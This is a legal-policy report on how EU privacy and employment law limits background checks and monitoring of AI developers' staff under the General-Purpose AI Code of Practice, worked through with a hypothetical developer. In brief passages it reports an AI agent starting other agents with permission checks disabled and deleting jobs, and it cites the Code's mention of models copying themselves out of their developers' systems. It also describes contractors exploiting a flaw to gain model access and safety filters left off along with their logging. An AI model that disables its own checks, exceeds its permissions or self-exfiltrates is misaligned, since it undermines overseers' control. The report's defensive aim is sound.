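# Vetting and monitoring AI developers' staff under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice: what European employment and privacy law allows

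## What the Code requires against insiders, and which laws limit it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary European Union code, published in July 2025, that providers of general-purpose AI models can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. One of the Code's three chapters, Safety and Security, applies only to models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, whose misuse or failure could do serious harm across the EU. A provider that signs this chapter (a Signatory) commits, among other things, to run background checks on some of its staff and to test their integrity periodically. European privacy and employment law restricts both practices.

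### Model weights and the insider

Model weights, which the Code calls model parameters, are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Setting them takes a developer months of work on very expensive computers, but copying them is easy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone with the copy and enough hardware can run the model or retrain it until it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and the developer cannot get the copy back.

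An insider is an employee, contractor or other person with authorised access who could steal, leak or sabotage a model. One insider may be able to do this alone, because insiders already work behind the defences that an outside attacker would first have to get through.

The best-documented case of an AI company's employee stealing from it is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. In March 2024 the US Department of Justice announced an indictment alleging that Ding had copied confidential files to a personal account while secretly tied to AI companies in China. According to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), he copied more than 2,000 pages between May 2022 and April 2023. While at Google, Ding also negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company. In January 2026 a jury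 convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August the trial judge acquitted him of espionage but upheld the theft conviction, calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

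The second case is more recent and has not yet gone to trial. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port behind the television of an executive conference room in San Francisco. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the complaint against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined in July 2025 and had no authority to enter the room. Corridor cameras had filmed him nearby on several dates. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and the FBI says it filmed him checking behind the television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the company dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

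Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations and faces no espionage charge. His trial is set for 20 January 2027, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026). On 24 November a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. According to the defence motion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets.

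Neither case is known to have involved weights, so they are evidence about insiders in general rather than the specific loss the Code is meant to prevent. They also offer little support for checks at hiring. Ding formed his Chinese business ties after Google hired him, by which time a check on his application would have been years out of date. In the OpenAI case, an office search turned up the device, and cameras led to the suspect. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that security researchers instead concluded that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. The workers' objection starts from the fact that cameras and access logs also record every colleague who did nothing wrong.

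### Whom the Code binds

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the rule behind its security measures, Article 55 of the AI Act, is binding. It requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk and to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. A provider that does not sign the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting Article 55. Adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues).

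The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers, has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among them. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Article 101 of the Act caps a fine on a model provider at 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

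The chapter's drafters expected it to matter to only about 5 to 15 companies. The Commission's first list of Signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Other providers can join later, so readers interested in a particular company should check the Commission's current list.

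### The insider provisions

Measure 6.1 requires a Signatory to write down a Security Goal naming the kinds of attacker its protections are meant to stop, including insider threats. The glossary of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines insider threats to include disgruntled employees, industrial spies hired as staff, senior management, accidental leaks, and AI models that copy themselves out of the developer's systems. Because senior management is included, a vetting programme that exempted the founders would not match the definition.

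The glossary describes outside attackers who do not work for a state as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It gives no similar description of insiders, so each Signatory has to decide whether it is guarding against a careless engineer, a bribed one, or one working for a foreign intelligence service. These threats would justify very different levels of checking.

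Appendix 4 then lists the protections. Each entry pairs a mitigation objective, the security result that the Signatory must achieve, with a specific measure for achieving it. Six entries directly concern staff.

| Provision | Mitigation objective | Listed measure | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendix 4.3, point 1 | No unnecessary access to weights through software interfaces | Explicit authorisation of the people and programs that need it, with multi-factor login | Review at least every six months |
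| Appendix 4.3, point 4 | Less risk from insiders and hijacked accounts | A limit on the number of people with non-hardened access | Not stated |
| Appendix 4.4, point 1 | Protection of weights from insiders seeking work-related access | Background checks on employees and contractors | Not stated |
| Appendix 4.4, point 2 | Awareness of insider risk | Training in recognising and reporting it | Not stated |
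| Appendix 4.5, point 4 | Proof that the insider protections work | Personnel integrity testing | "Periodic" |
| Appendix 4.5, point 6 | Detection of suspicious or malicious activity | Detection software on all networks and devices | Not stated |

Non-hardened access is access to the weights without protections such as a cap on outgoing data. An integrity test is a staged situation that checks whether a worker follows security rules or resists an improper offer. The detection software consists of endpoint detection and response (EDR), which records activity on each laptop or server and flags signs of an attack, and intrusion detection, which mostly does the same for network traffic.

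The entries differ in how many people they cover. Background checks apply to people with access to weights, while detection software goes on every company device. The entries on integrity tests and training don't define a group. The wording on integrity tests is also firmer than that of the neighbouring entries. The Signatory commissions outside security reviews, simulated attacks and bug bounties only "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks", but the entry on integrity testing has no such qualifier.

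### Who "might reasonably obtain" access

Velmont, a hypothetical developer, illustrates the scope. It has 600 staff in Munich, Paris and Dublin, 180 of whom can access unreleased model weights. It has signed the Safety and Security chapter, and its newest model is more capable than any model whose weights are free to download.

Appendix 4.4 calls for checks on employees and contractors who "have or might reasonably obtain" either of two kinds of access. The first is read or write access to the unreleased weights. At Velmont, the researchers who load saved copies of the model and the engineers who run the training cluster have this access. The second is access to the systems that control who can reach the weights. This covers an administrator of the login system or the person who manages the encryption keys, even if they never open a weight file, because either could give someone else access.

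"Might reasonably obtain" is harder to interpret. It plainly covers an engineer on the emergency rota who receives access when something breaks at night, and a researcher due to join the training team next month. It hardly covers a salesperson who uses the unreleased model through a chat window and sees its answers but not its weights. A skilled engineer who could get at the weights by exploiting a software flaw is somewhere in between. If "obtain" includes obtaining by breaking the rules, most of Velmont's technical staff would need a check. The word "reasonably" suggests a narrower reading, limited to access that could foreseeably come with the person's job. That reading is also far easier to defend under privacy law, where Velmont has to justify every additional person it investigates. Even so, more than the 180 people would need a check unless Velmont first reduces access.

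The objective in this entry covers insiders attempting to gain work-related access, such as a spy applying for a job or an employee seeking a transfer, but the measure also covers people who have had access for years. Velmont can therefore tie a check on a new recruit directly to the objective. For a researcher with eight years' service, it has to argue that the check serves the objective, for instance by showing that circumstances change after hiring, as Ding's did.

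### Replacing a listed measure

Under Measure 6.2 of the Code, a Signatory that cannot or would rather not use a measure in Appendices 4.1 to 4.5 may replace it with an alternative that achieves the same mitigation objective. The Signatory must describe its protections and justify each substitution in the Model Report, the document on a model's risks that it gives to the AI Office.

Measure 6.2 gives a company's organisational context and digital infrastructure as examples of reasons to deviate. It does not mention legal prohibitions, but these are only examples, and a voluntary code cannot oblige anyone to break a statute, so a national ban on a certain check should also be a valid reason. The company must still meet the objective. If Velmont may not ask for criminal records in one country, it has to protect the weights from a dishonest recruit there in another way, perhaps by making sure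 that no single person can copy them.

Measure 6.2 also lets a Signatory introduce protections in stages as a model becomes more capable. Velmont could begin with light checks while a model is small and weak, and deepen them as training goes on. Velmont may also be small enough to give less detail in its Model Report, as the Code allows for small and mid-sized companies, but it would still have to implement the security measures.

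Some models are exempt from all of Commitment 6, the security part of the Code. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, since stealing it would give a thief little that is not already freely available. The commitment also ends for a model once the developer publishes its weights or securely deletes them. Another company's release of a more capable open model could therefore immediately exempt one of Velmont's older systems. The Code would then no longer give Velmont a reason to vet staff who work only on that system. Article 55 contains no such exemption, so Velmont would still have some cybersecurity duty.

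### What the Code does not settle

The glossary does not define "background check". The term could mean confirming a passport and a degree, or searching criminal records, debts, social media and family ties abroad. Appendix 4 also does not specify how many years back to look, whether to repeat the check, who should carry it out, which findings should lead to a person losing access, or whether that person may respond before losing it. A Signatory could satisfy the wording with a fairly limited check, but would then have to explain to the AI Office how that check protects the weights.

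The Code also barely mentions employment and privacy law. The recitals, the glossary and Appendix 4 contain no reference to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), labour law or works councils. Recital (d) describes the chapter as part of a wider body of EU law that complements it, and names one directive that protects workers, the Whistleblower Directive. Appendix 1 mentions privacy and data protection, but only as things that an AI model might endanger. In recital (c), proportionality means proportion to the systemic risk, and does not include weighing the rights of the person under investigation. Under recital (i), readers are to interpret every measure in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk. A security officer who read only the Code could easily conclude that deeper checks are always better.

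### The three layers of limits

The first law that limits vetting and monitoring is the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, which applies directly in every Member State. It covers nearly everything an employer does with a background check, from the first question to the deletion of the file. The employer needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 and must tell people what it is doing with their data. It may collect no more than its purpose requires. Stricter rules apply to sensitive matters such as health, religion and political opinions, and Article 10 restricts data on convictions and offences. If the risk to people's rights is likely to be high, Article 35 requires a written impact assessment beforehand. Breaking the core rules can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, which is more than the AI Act's maximum for model providers, so checking more is not the safer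 choice for Velmont.

National labour law adds a second set of limits. Article 88 GDPR allows Member States to make more specific rules for employees' data, and national courts and legislatures had already long limited what employers may ask. German courts permit a question only where the employer has a legitimate, job-related interest in the answer. The French Labour Code requires the information an employer seeks from an applicant to have a direct and necessary link to the post. In Ireland, it is an offence to make job applicants use their own right of access to obtain records for the employer, which would otherwise be a way around the limits on criminal records. One standard questionnaire for offices in all three countries is therefore likely to break the rules in at least one of them.

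The third limit is the law on staff representation, which governs how the employer decides as well as what it may decide. A works council is a body elected by employees. The employer must inform it, consult it or, on some matters, get its agreement before acting. Where German employees have elected a works council, it has a right of co-determination over technical systems capable of monitoring behaviour or performance, so the employer may not switch on such a system until the council agrees or a conciliation body decides. In France, the employer must first consult the equivalent body, the social and economic committee, but the committee has no veto. Irish law gives employees of larger companies a right to information and consultation, generally only once enough of them have asked for it. For the same detection software, Velmont may therefore need an agreement in Munich and a consultation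 in Paris, while in Dublin the procedure depends on whether staff have asked for one.

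## Limiting who can reach the weights

Velmont can make every later step easier by first cutting the number of people who can reach its weights. That leaves fewer people to vet and monitor, and fewer accounts that an outside attacker could hijack to reach the weights. The cut follows the principle of least privilege, which gives each person only the access their task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it.

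Privacy law also favours this order. Five of the six legal bases in the GDPR (all except consent) require the use of personal data to be necessary for some purpose, and it is hard to call a measure necessary if a less intrusive one would work as well. Closing an account that nobody needs intrudes very little on anyone's privacy. If Velmont investigated all 180 people on its list, those who don't need the weights, but not those who do, could object that the company should have removed their access instead.

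### Listing every route

The first task is an inventory of every way to reach the weights. In the Code, Samwald and colleagues call for a registry of all devices and locations that store them, so Velmont can take each copy in turn and ask who could read it, alter it, unlock it or carry it away. The answers will include more than the people with permission to open the files:

- researchers who load saved copies of the model, and engineers who debug training runs
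- engineers and automated programs that write new versions during training, and so could also sabotage them
- administrators of the login system, the encryption keys and the backups, and anyone who can change the code that checks permissions
- technicians, guards and cleaners who can enter the data centre
- staff of cloud providers, maintenance firms and other contractors
- AI agents that act with an employee's permissions.

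Developers can easily overlook contractors because outside firms hold their personnel records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic models outside their assigned work. This access remained open for several weeks until an outside tip revealed it in April 2026. The contractors could use the models but took no weights.

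An access inventory that lists only people leaves a newer gap, because it misses AI agents. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and old instructions led it to start more agents with their permission checks switched off. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of Anthropic's report, the company found out only because one of the agents deleted a large number of jobs.

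Velmont then assigns each route to a role and writes down the task that requires it. It closes any route it cannot match to a current task.

### Access on request

For the routes that remain, Velmont should replace standing access, which people hold whether or not they use it, with access on request. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a working version. An employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a second person's approval at that moment. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report adds that accounts with special powers over its cloud systems must log in again every hour, which reduces how long a thief could use a stolen login.

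Velmont should have a stricter rule for exporting a full copy, because each export creates another set of weights to protect. It should require two people, one of them senior, to approve each export, and it should record where the copy goes. It should also review the whole list at least every six months, as the Code specifies.

Access on request reduces the number of people who can open the weights at any one moment, but does not by itself reduce the number Velmont has to vet. The Code's background checks extend to people who might reasonably obtain access, which plainly includes anyone who can get it by filling in a form. If all 180 people may apply, Velmont still has to vet all 180. To shrink that group, it has to reduce the number of people eligible to apply.

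### How small the group should be

The Code gives no number. The most detailed public guidance is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), for which the American research organisation RAND interviewed about 30 experts on security, AI and insider threats. It sets out five security levels, and the third, SL3, is the first meant to stop insiders. Appendix 4 of the Code does not cite RAND, but several of its measures also appear in SL3, including limits on how fast data can leave through an interface. The evaluation organisation METR based its template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), mainly on the Code and used SL3 as the security goal for several dangerous capabilities. A Signatory can therefore reasonably use SL3 as a benchmark.

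SL3 allows at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights, in an environment that restricts how much data comes out. At most 50 may work with the weights directly, on a network with no outside connection, and at most 20 may make copies. Nobody may have permanent access, and third-party services may have no access at all.

The number of people who can reach the weights still matters when outgoing data is limited. RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each researcher. Velmont's newest model fills 1,000 gigabytes, but a thief might manage with a compressed or partial copy, so RAND advises assuming an effective size of a tenth or less. At 100 gigabytes, one dishonest researcher would need 100 months to remove the model. An attacker who had hijacked 30 researchers' accounts would need a little over three months, and one with 100 accounts would need one month.

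Some of the experts told RAND that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND thinks better interfaces ease the conflict considerably, because researchers can then do much of their work without being able to copy the model.

Even if Velmont meets these limits and has fewer than 100 people on the list, it would still have to argue under the GDPR that each of them needs to be there. RAND also recommends background checks on all employees, and extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights or other sensitive systems. The Code calls for checks on a narrower group and sets no interval, so Velmont would have to justify any such schedule itself.

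### What developers have disclosed

Anthropic's published controls are designed mainly to stop people who are not on the access list. ASL-3, its security standard for its most capable models, does not cover "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic kept that exclusion and said that no leading AI developer could yet stop such insiders or the most capable state attackers, according to ai.rud.is. ASL-3 is a company standard, but the Code requires a Signatory's Security Goal to cover insiders, with no exemption for those who have authorised access. Velmont has to rely on the approval rule, vetting and monitoring to guard against them.

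The public evidence about OpenAI comes largely from staff. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the company's practices, who described years of internal warnings. They said OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone who could open it could see the details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain model weights. One of the sources said the company reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026.

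These accounts are anonymous and concern code and research notes, so they do not show that too many people could reach OpenAI's weights. They do show that a list of who can reach the weights leaves other valuable information unprotected. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a company can gather its weights on a few guarded servers, but its know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing information so that few people know all of it. They expect the strictest versions to hamper daily work more than weight security does. The researchers and engineers whom Velmont removes from the weights list will still know a great deal about how it trains its models. However, the Code's provision on background checks covers access to weights, so Velmont could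 not cite it to justify vetting everyone with valuable knowledge.

### Cutting Velmont's list from 180 to 30

Velmont's figure of 180 came from the permission settings on its storage system. The inventory adds 12 administrators who could grant themselves access and nine contractors who can enter the data centre alone, which brings the starting point to 201.

| Role | Before | After | What the others use instead |
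|---|---|---|---|
| Model researchers | 90 | 6 | A fine-tuning service that hides the weights |
| Interpretability researchers, who study a model's inner workings | 20 | 8 | Experiments that the eight run for them |
| Training-cluster engineers | 24 | 6 | Dashboards and error reports |
| Product engineers | 30 | 3 | An automated release system |
| Managers and former project members | 16 | 0 | Nothing, as they have no current task |
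| Login, key and backup administrators | 12 (not on the list) | 7 | Ordinary IT accounts |
| Data-centre contractors | 9 (not on the list) | 0 | Escorted visits to encrypted machines |
| Total | 201 | 30 | |

The fine-tuning service does the most to reduce the number of staff who need access to the weights. It follows a design that RAND describes, in which a researcher sends inputs to the model, receives the output of its final layer and sends back the corrections needed for training, while the weights stay on the server. Developers need to build the service carefully, because if it had a function that returned any single weight on request, a thief could copy the model by calling that function a trillion times.

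The eight interpretability researchers work in an environment that caps output, so they could take very little of the weights away. They stay on the list because their code still reads the weights. The Code does not say whether this counts as read access, and Velmont would find it awkward to argue later that it did not.

The cut makes research and maintenance slower. The 84 model researchers who lose access can no longer inspect individual weights, merge two versions of a model or trace a numerical fault by hand. RAND notes that popular debugging and interpretability tools are designed for full access to the weights, so Velmont would have to adapt or replace them. The 12 interpretability researchers now have to wait for a colleague. If each of these 96 people needs two runs a week that they could once have done alone, and loses two hours on each, Velmont loses 384 hours a week. That is almost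 the working time of ten people, though some would do other work while they waited. The six cluster engineers will each be on call one week in six, and someone else must be awake to approve their access when a training run fails at night.

Velmont can make losing access to the weights easier on researchers by letting them test ideas on openly available models, or on its own older models that the Code exempts from its security measures. Those who leave the access list also benefit, because the Code no longer gives Velmont a reason to check their backgrounds.

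Velmont's decision to make these cuts by task matters because if it had kept the 30 people managers trusted most, or dropped those with relatives in certain countries, it would have been running an informal background check. Staff would have had no stated standard to meet and no chance to respond, and the check might have been discriminatory.

### How the list goes wrong

People tend to collect permissions as they change jobs. The 16 managers and former project members at Velmont had dormant permissions, which they no longer used but an attacker could. Reviews every six months are too slow to catch this alone, because an engineer who changed teams the day after a review could keep access for almost half a year. Velmont should therefore end access on the day someone moves or leaves. Managers reviewing a long list of names may also approve them all out of habit, so it is safer for access to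 lapse unless the manager gives a current reason for keeping it.

The list also omits administrators, because the permission settings show who may open a file but not who may change the settings. Velmont should test whether each administrator could give themselves or a friend access without anyone else's approval. The test should include emergency accounts and any command that overrides the two-person rule.

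Exceptions are the third weakness, and they usually begin with a good reason, such as a deadline or a broken approval tool. In 2025 Anthropic said it still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Exceptions can last for months. In a later failure at Anthropic, which did not involve access to weights, all traffic from the firms supplying human feedback ran from May 2025 to April 2026 without the filters that block dangerous biological content. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so nothing reached reviewers. At Velmont, every exception should have a named owner and an expiry date, and no exception should switch off logging.

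### The list is personal data too

Access controls intrude far less than background checks, but the GDPR still applies to them because access logs contain personal data, meaning any information relating to an identifiable person. A log records who asked for the weights, when and why they asked, and who approved the request. In *Worten* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that a record of when each employee starts and finishes work is personal data. An access log can reveal similar information about working hours, as well as who is on a confidential project and who has stopped working on it.

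Velmont therefore has to tell staff that the log exists and what it is for, limit who can read it, and set a date for deleting old entries. Keeping entries for a year would let Velmont compare two successive reviews. Employees can ask to see the entries about themselves. Managers should not use the log to measure how hard people work, and Velmont needs a separate justification to search it for suspicious behaviour. In Munich, the works council will probably have a say before Velmont switches the system on.

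If the form for requesting access has an open text box, someone will eventually write that they are covering for a colleague who is in hospital, and the security log will then contain health data. A short menu of reasons and a task number would avoid this and make the six-monthly review quicker. Security and privacy are both reasons to keep the finished list confidential, because it names the 30 people whom a foreign intelligence service would most want to approach.

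## Finding a legal basis for background checks

Velmont's shorter access list has 30 people who need the weights for their work, and the Code calls for background checks on them. Before Velmont looks into anyone's past, it has to choose among the six legal bases in Article 6 GDPR. Two don't apply here. Vital interests covers emergencies, such as treating an unconscious patient, and the public-task ground covers bodies that a law has given a public task. That leaves consent, contract, legal obligation and legitimate interests.

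The choice of legal basis determines what a worker can do about the check. An engineer who has consented can withdraw her consent at any time. If her employer relies on legitimate interests, she can object, and the employer must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. She has neither right if the check rests on a legal obligation. The company must also identify its purpose and legal basis from the outset and tell the person both, according to *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR* (2024), a consultation draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national privacy regulators agree on common guidance. Velmont should not count on switching to another basis once a regulator has rejected the one it picked.

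### Consent and contract

Consent is valid only if it is informed, specific and freely given, and under recital 43 GDPR it should not serve as the legal basis where one side has much more power than the other. A candidate who refuses a check usually loses the job, and an employee who refuses may lose access and with it most of their work. Consent is also unreliable for security, because a dishonest engineer could pass the check, start work and then withdraw consent, and Velmont would have to stop using the results. Consent can work where refusal has no adverse consequences, for instance if candidates may choose between showing a passport at the office and using a video service that scans their face.

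The contract ground covers data that an employer needs to perform its contract with the worker, such as bank details for paying a salary, or to take steps that the worker has requested before signing. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that the processing must be objectively indispensable to a purpose that is integral to the contract. Confirming a degree that the job requires might meet that test. A wider security check probably would not, because an engineer can run a training cluster without her employer knowing who else she has worked for. Velmont cannot fix this by writing the check into the contract, because that would not make it objectively indispensable.

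### Does the AI Act oblige a developer to vet?

Legal obligation would be the most convenient ground for Velmont, because staff could not object. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. Article 55 of the AI Act obliges Velmont to ensure adequate cybersecurity for its model.
2. Cybersecurity is inadequate if an insider can easily take the weights.
3. The Act lets providers rely on the Code to show compliance, and the Code lists background checks as a protection against insiders.
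4. Velmont therefore cannot comply with Article 55 without background checks.
5. Article 6(1)(c) GDPR permits any use of personal data that is necessary to comply with a legal obligation, so it permits the checks.

The first two premises are sound. Recital 115 of the AI Act mentions model theft and unauthorised access among the threats providers should consider. However, the protections it suggests are operational security measures, technical solutions and access controls, and it does not mention investigating staff.

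Article 55 of the AI Act is a doubtful legal basis for background checks because Article 6(3) GDPR requires EU or national law to lay down the basis for the processing, determine its purpose and be proportionate to its aim. Article 55 states the cybersecurity duty in a single line and doesn't mention employees, personal data or checks. An engineer who read it could hardly foresee that her employer would call her former manager. EU legislators have expressly provided for background checks on certain critical infrastructure staff, which suggests that they did not provide for them by implication in Article 55. Article 2(7) of the AI Act also states that the Act does not affect the GDPR.

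The Code cannot supply what Article 55 lacks, because it is a voluntary document that Velmont chose to sign. If signing were enough, companies could give themselves permission to process data. Article 56 of the Act lets the Commission give a code general validity across the EU, which would change the Code's status somewhat. Even then, the fourth premise would be false as it stands, because Measure 6.2 permits substitutes for the listed measures. A developer could therefore comply with the Code without running background checks.

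Velmont's best reply is that a general duty can sometimes be a legal basis. Article 28 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to protect the privacy, safety and security of minors but lets them choose suitable measures. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) still accept this duty as a possible legal basis under Article 6(1)(c), provided that the platform can show its processing is necessary and proportionate. Velmont can add that companies can meet almost any broad duty in more than one way, so if the existence of an alternative defeated necessity, almost no broad duty could justify using personal data. Velmont would then need to show only that nothing less intrusive would protect the weights equally well in its own systems.

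This reply has some force, but it supports only light checks. Under the same guidelines, platforms should avoid age checks that allow unambiguous identification of users, and should not store people's ages permanently on the basis of Article 28 alone. By analogy, Article 55 might support checking a new engineer's identity, but hardly a search of her finances. The guidelines do not concern the AI Act, so even this is a guess about how regulators would reason. And once Velmont has proved that no gentler measure would do, it has already met much of what the legitimate-interests ground requires. It is safer for Velmont to rely on that ground and cite Article 55 as a reason why its interest carries weight.

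### The legitimate-interests test for one engineer

The final version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR* (2026) dates from 10 November 2026. To rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis, a company must pursue a legitimate interest, need the data for it, and show that the person's interests and rights do not override that interest. It must assess all this in writing before it begins processing the data. According to the EDPB, companies need not treat this basis as a last resort, but they should not choose it automatically because it looks less demanding.

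Suppose Marta applies for one of Velmont's six training-cluster posts, which give read and write access to the newest model. Velmont wants to confirm her identity and degree, check her last five years of employment and ask about outside business interests.

An interest is legitimate only if it is lawful, clearly articulated, present and effective. "Security" on its own is too vague. The EDPB's 2024 draft gives the example of a neighbourhood group that wants cameras "for the greater good of society" but cannot point to a specific safety problem. Velmont should write that it wants to stop an insider from copying or sabotaging the weights of a named model, which it has a duty to protect. It should also describe the interest as its own, because the draft distinguishes a company's interests from those of the wider community, which mainly fall under the grounds of legal obligation and public task.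 Velmont may mention that a stolen model could endanger the public, but its case should rest on its property, its trade secrets and its duty under Article 55.

The interest must also exist now. In another of the draft's examples, a newspaper builds a database of former subscribers in case it launches a new magazine. Its interest does not qualify as legitimate because the magazine is hypothetical. Velmont can check Marta because her job gives her access from the start, but the same reasoning would not let it vet every junior programmer who might one day join the training team.

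Necessity is harder to show, because a check can be useful without being necessary. Velmont's short access list and its two-person rule for exports already protect the weights less intrusively, so a works council could fairly ask what a background check adds. An identity check can reveal that an applicant is using someone else's name, which approval rules cannot. Checking work history can expose an invented career. Asking about outside business is aimed at the kind of conflict that Linwei Ding had at Google, although asking only at hiring would not have caught him. Velmont should assess each item separately and drop any question if it cannot say what the answer would reveal about the risk to the weights.

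The last step is to balance Velmont's interest against Marta's. Losing the weights would be serious and irreversible, the job gives direct access to them, and the check covers few people and fairly ordinary professional facts. But Marta could miss out on the job because of a mistake, and she has little bargaining power. The EDPB's draft treats the employment relationship as a reason to assess the balance differently than for a customer, and warns employers against assuming that all workers share the same interests. Calling Marta's current employer would reveal that she is looking for another job, and calling a former employer in an authoritarian country might put her relatives there at risk. Velmont should let her explain such problems and offer other evidence.

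The applicant's reasonable expectations matter too. According to the draft, neither common industry practice nor a privacy notice proves that people expect a check. Their professional position and knowledge do affect what they can reasonably expect. An engineer applying for a job protecting a company's most valuable asset would expect questions about her identity and career, but probably not about her brother's debts.

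Safeguards can shift the balance, and the November 2026 version changed which ones count. Under the 2024 draft, only measures that go beyond what the GDPR already requires counted. According to Wery (2026), in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD*, the final text also counts safeguards that the GDPR requires and the positive effects of the processing. Prompt deletion should therefore now help Velmont's case. Velmont should go further by letting Marta answer any adverse finding before it decides, and by offering her a suitable post without weight access if one exists. Wery adds that it remains unclear how far a regulator may replace a company's reasonable assessment with its own.

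With these changes, the check on Marta probably passes. The same conclusion does not automatically apply to a researcher who has worked at Velmont for eight years. He never applied on these terms, Velmont already knows a good deal about him from his record there, and a bad result would harm him more.

### Criminal records and the Amazon decision

To process criminal-offence data, a private employer needs more than a legitimate interest or another ground in Article 6 GDPR. Article 10 also requires that the processing be either under official control or authorised by an EU or national law with appropriate safeguards. Whether such a law exists depends mostly on the country and the job. Article 55 of the AI Act does not qualify, because it does not mention convictions or contain safeguards for the people concerned. The legal-obligation argument would therefore fail for criminal-offence data even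 if it succeeded for ordinary data.

The leading example comes from Spain, where Amazon Road Transport, an Amazon subsidiary that contracts with freelance drivers, asked applicants for a certificate showing they had no criminal record. A trade union complained to the Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD. According to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Amazon Road Transport Spain S.L*, the company argued that Article 10 did not apply to certificates confirming that someone had no convictions.

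The AEPD rejected this on 11 February 2022, fined the company €2 million, and ordered it to stop the practice and erase the data. A clean certificate is also data about convictions, because it shows that the person has none. BDK Advokati's *Spain*, a law firm's account of the decision, describes the AEPD's concern that companies could otherwise build registers of people with clean records without special safeguards. According to Hogan Lovells' *Criminal background checks in Spain*, the AEPD considered that a signed statement from the applicant would also fall under Article 10, so an employer cannot avoid the rule by having applicants tick a box instead of providing a certificate.

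The AEPD then looked for a law that authorised the request and found none. Drivers of vehicles over 3.5 tonnes may need an official authorisation that depends partly on their trustworthiness. But public authorities assess that, and even they must consult transport registers rather than demand a criminal record certificate. The AEPD concluded that Amazon should simply check whether a driver held the right authorisation. This is the most awkward part of the decision for Velmont, because Amazon was not entitled to investigate drivers' trustworthiness itself, even though there was a good public reason for wanting trustworthy people in the job.

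The lack of an authorising law was enough to decide the case, but the AEPD went on to reject each ground that Amazon had claimed under Article 6:

- **Contract:** the company did not need the certificates to perform its contracts with the drivers.
- **Legitimate interests:** it had not carried out the required assessment or told applicants what interest it was pursuing, which also deprived them of the chance to object. Checking the official authorisation would have been less intrusive.
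- **Consent:** applicants had received no detailed information, had not agreed to each purpose separately and could not refuse without losing the work.

The decision does not bind regulators outside Spain, and Spanish law is strict. Article 10 of Spain's data protection act limits the use of criminal data almost entirely to cases that a statute permits, and consent does not override that limit. But the AEPD's reading of what counts as criminal-offence data also rests on the GDPR, so Velmont would be unwise to assume that regulators in Germany, France or Ireland would define the term more narrowly.

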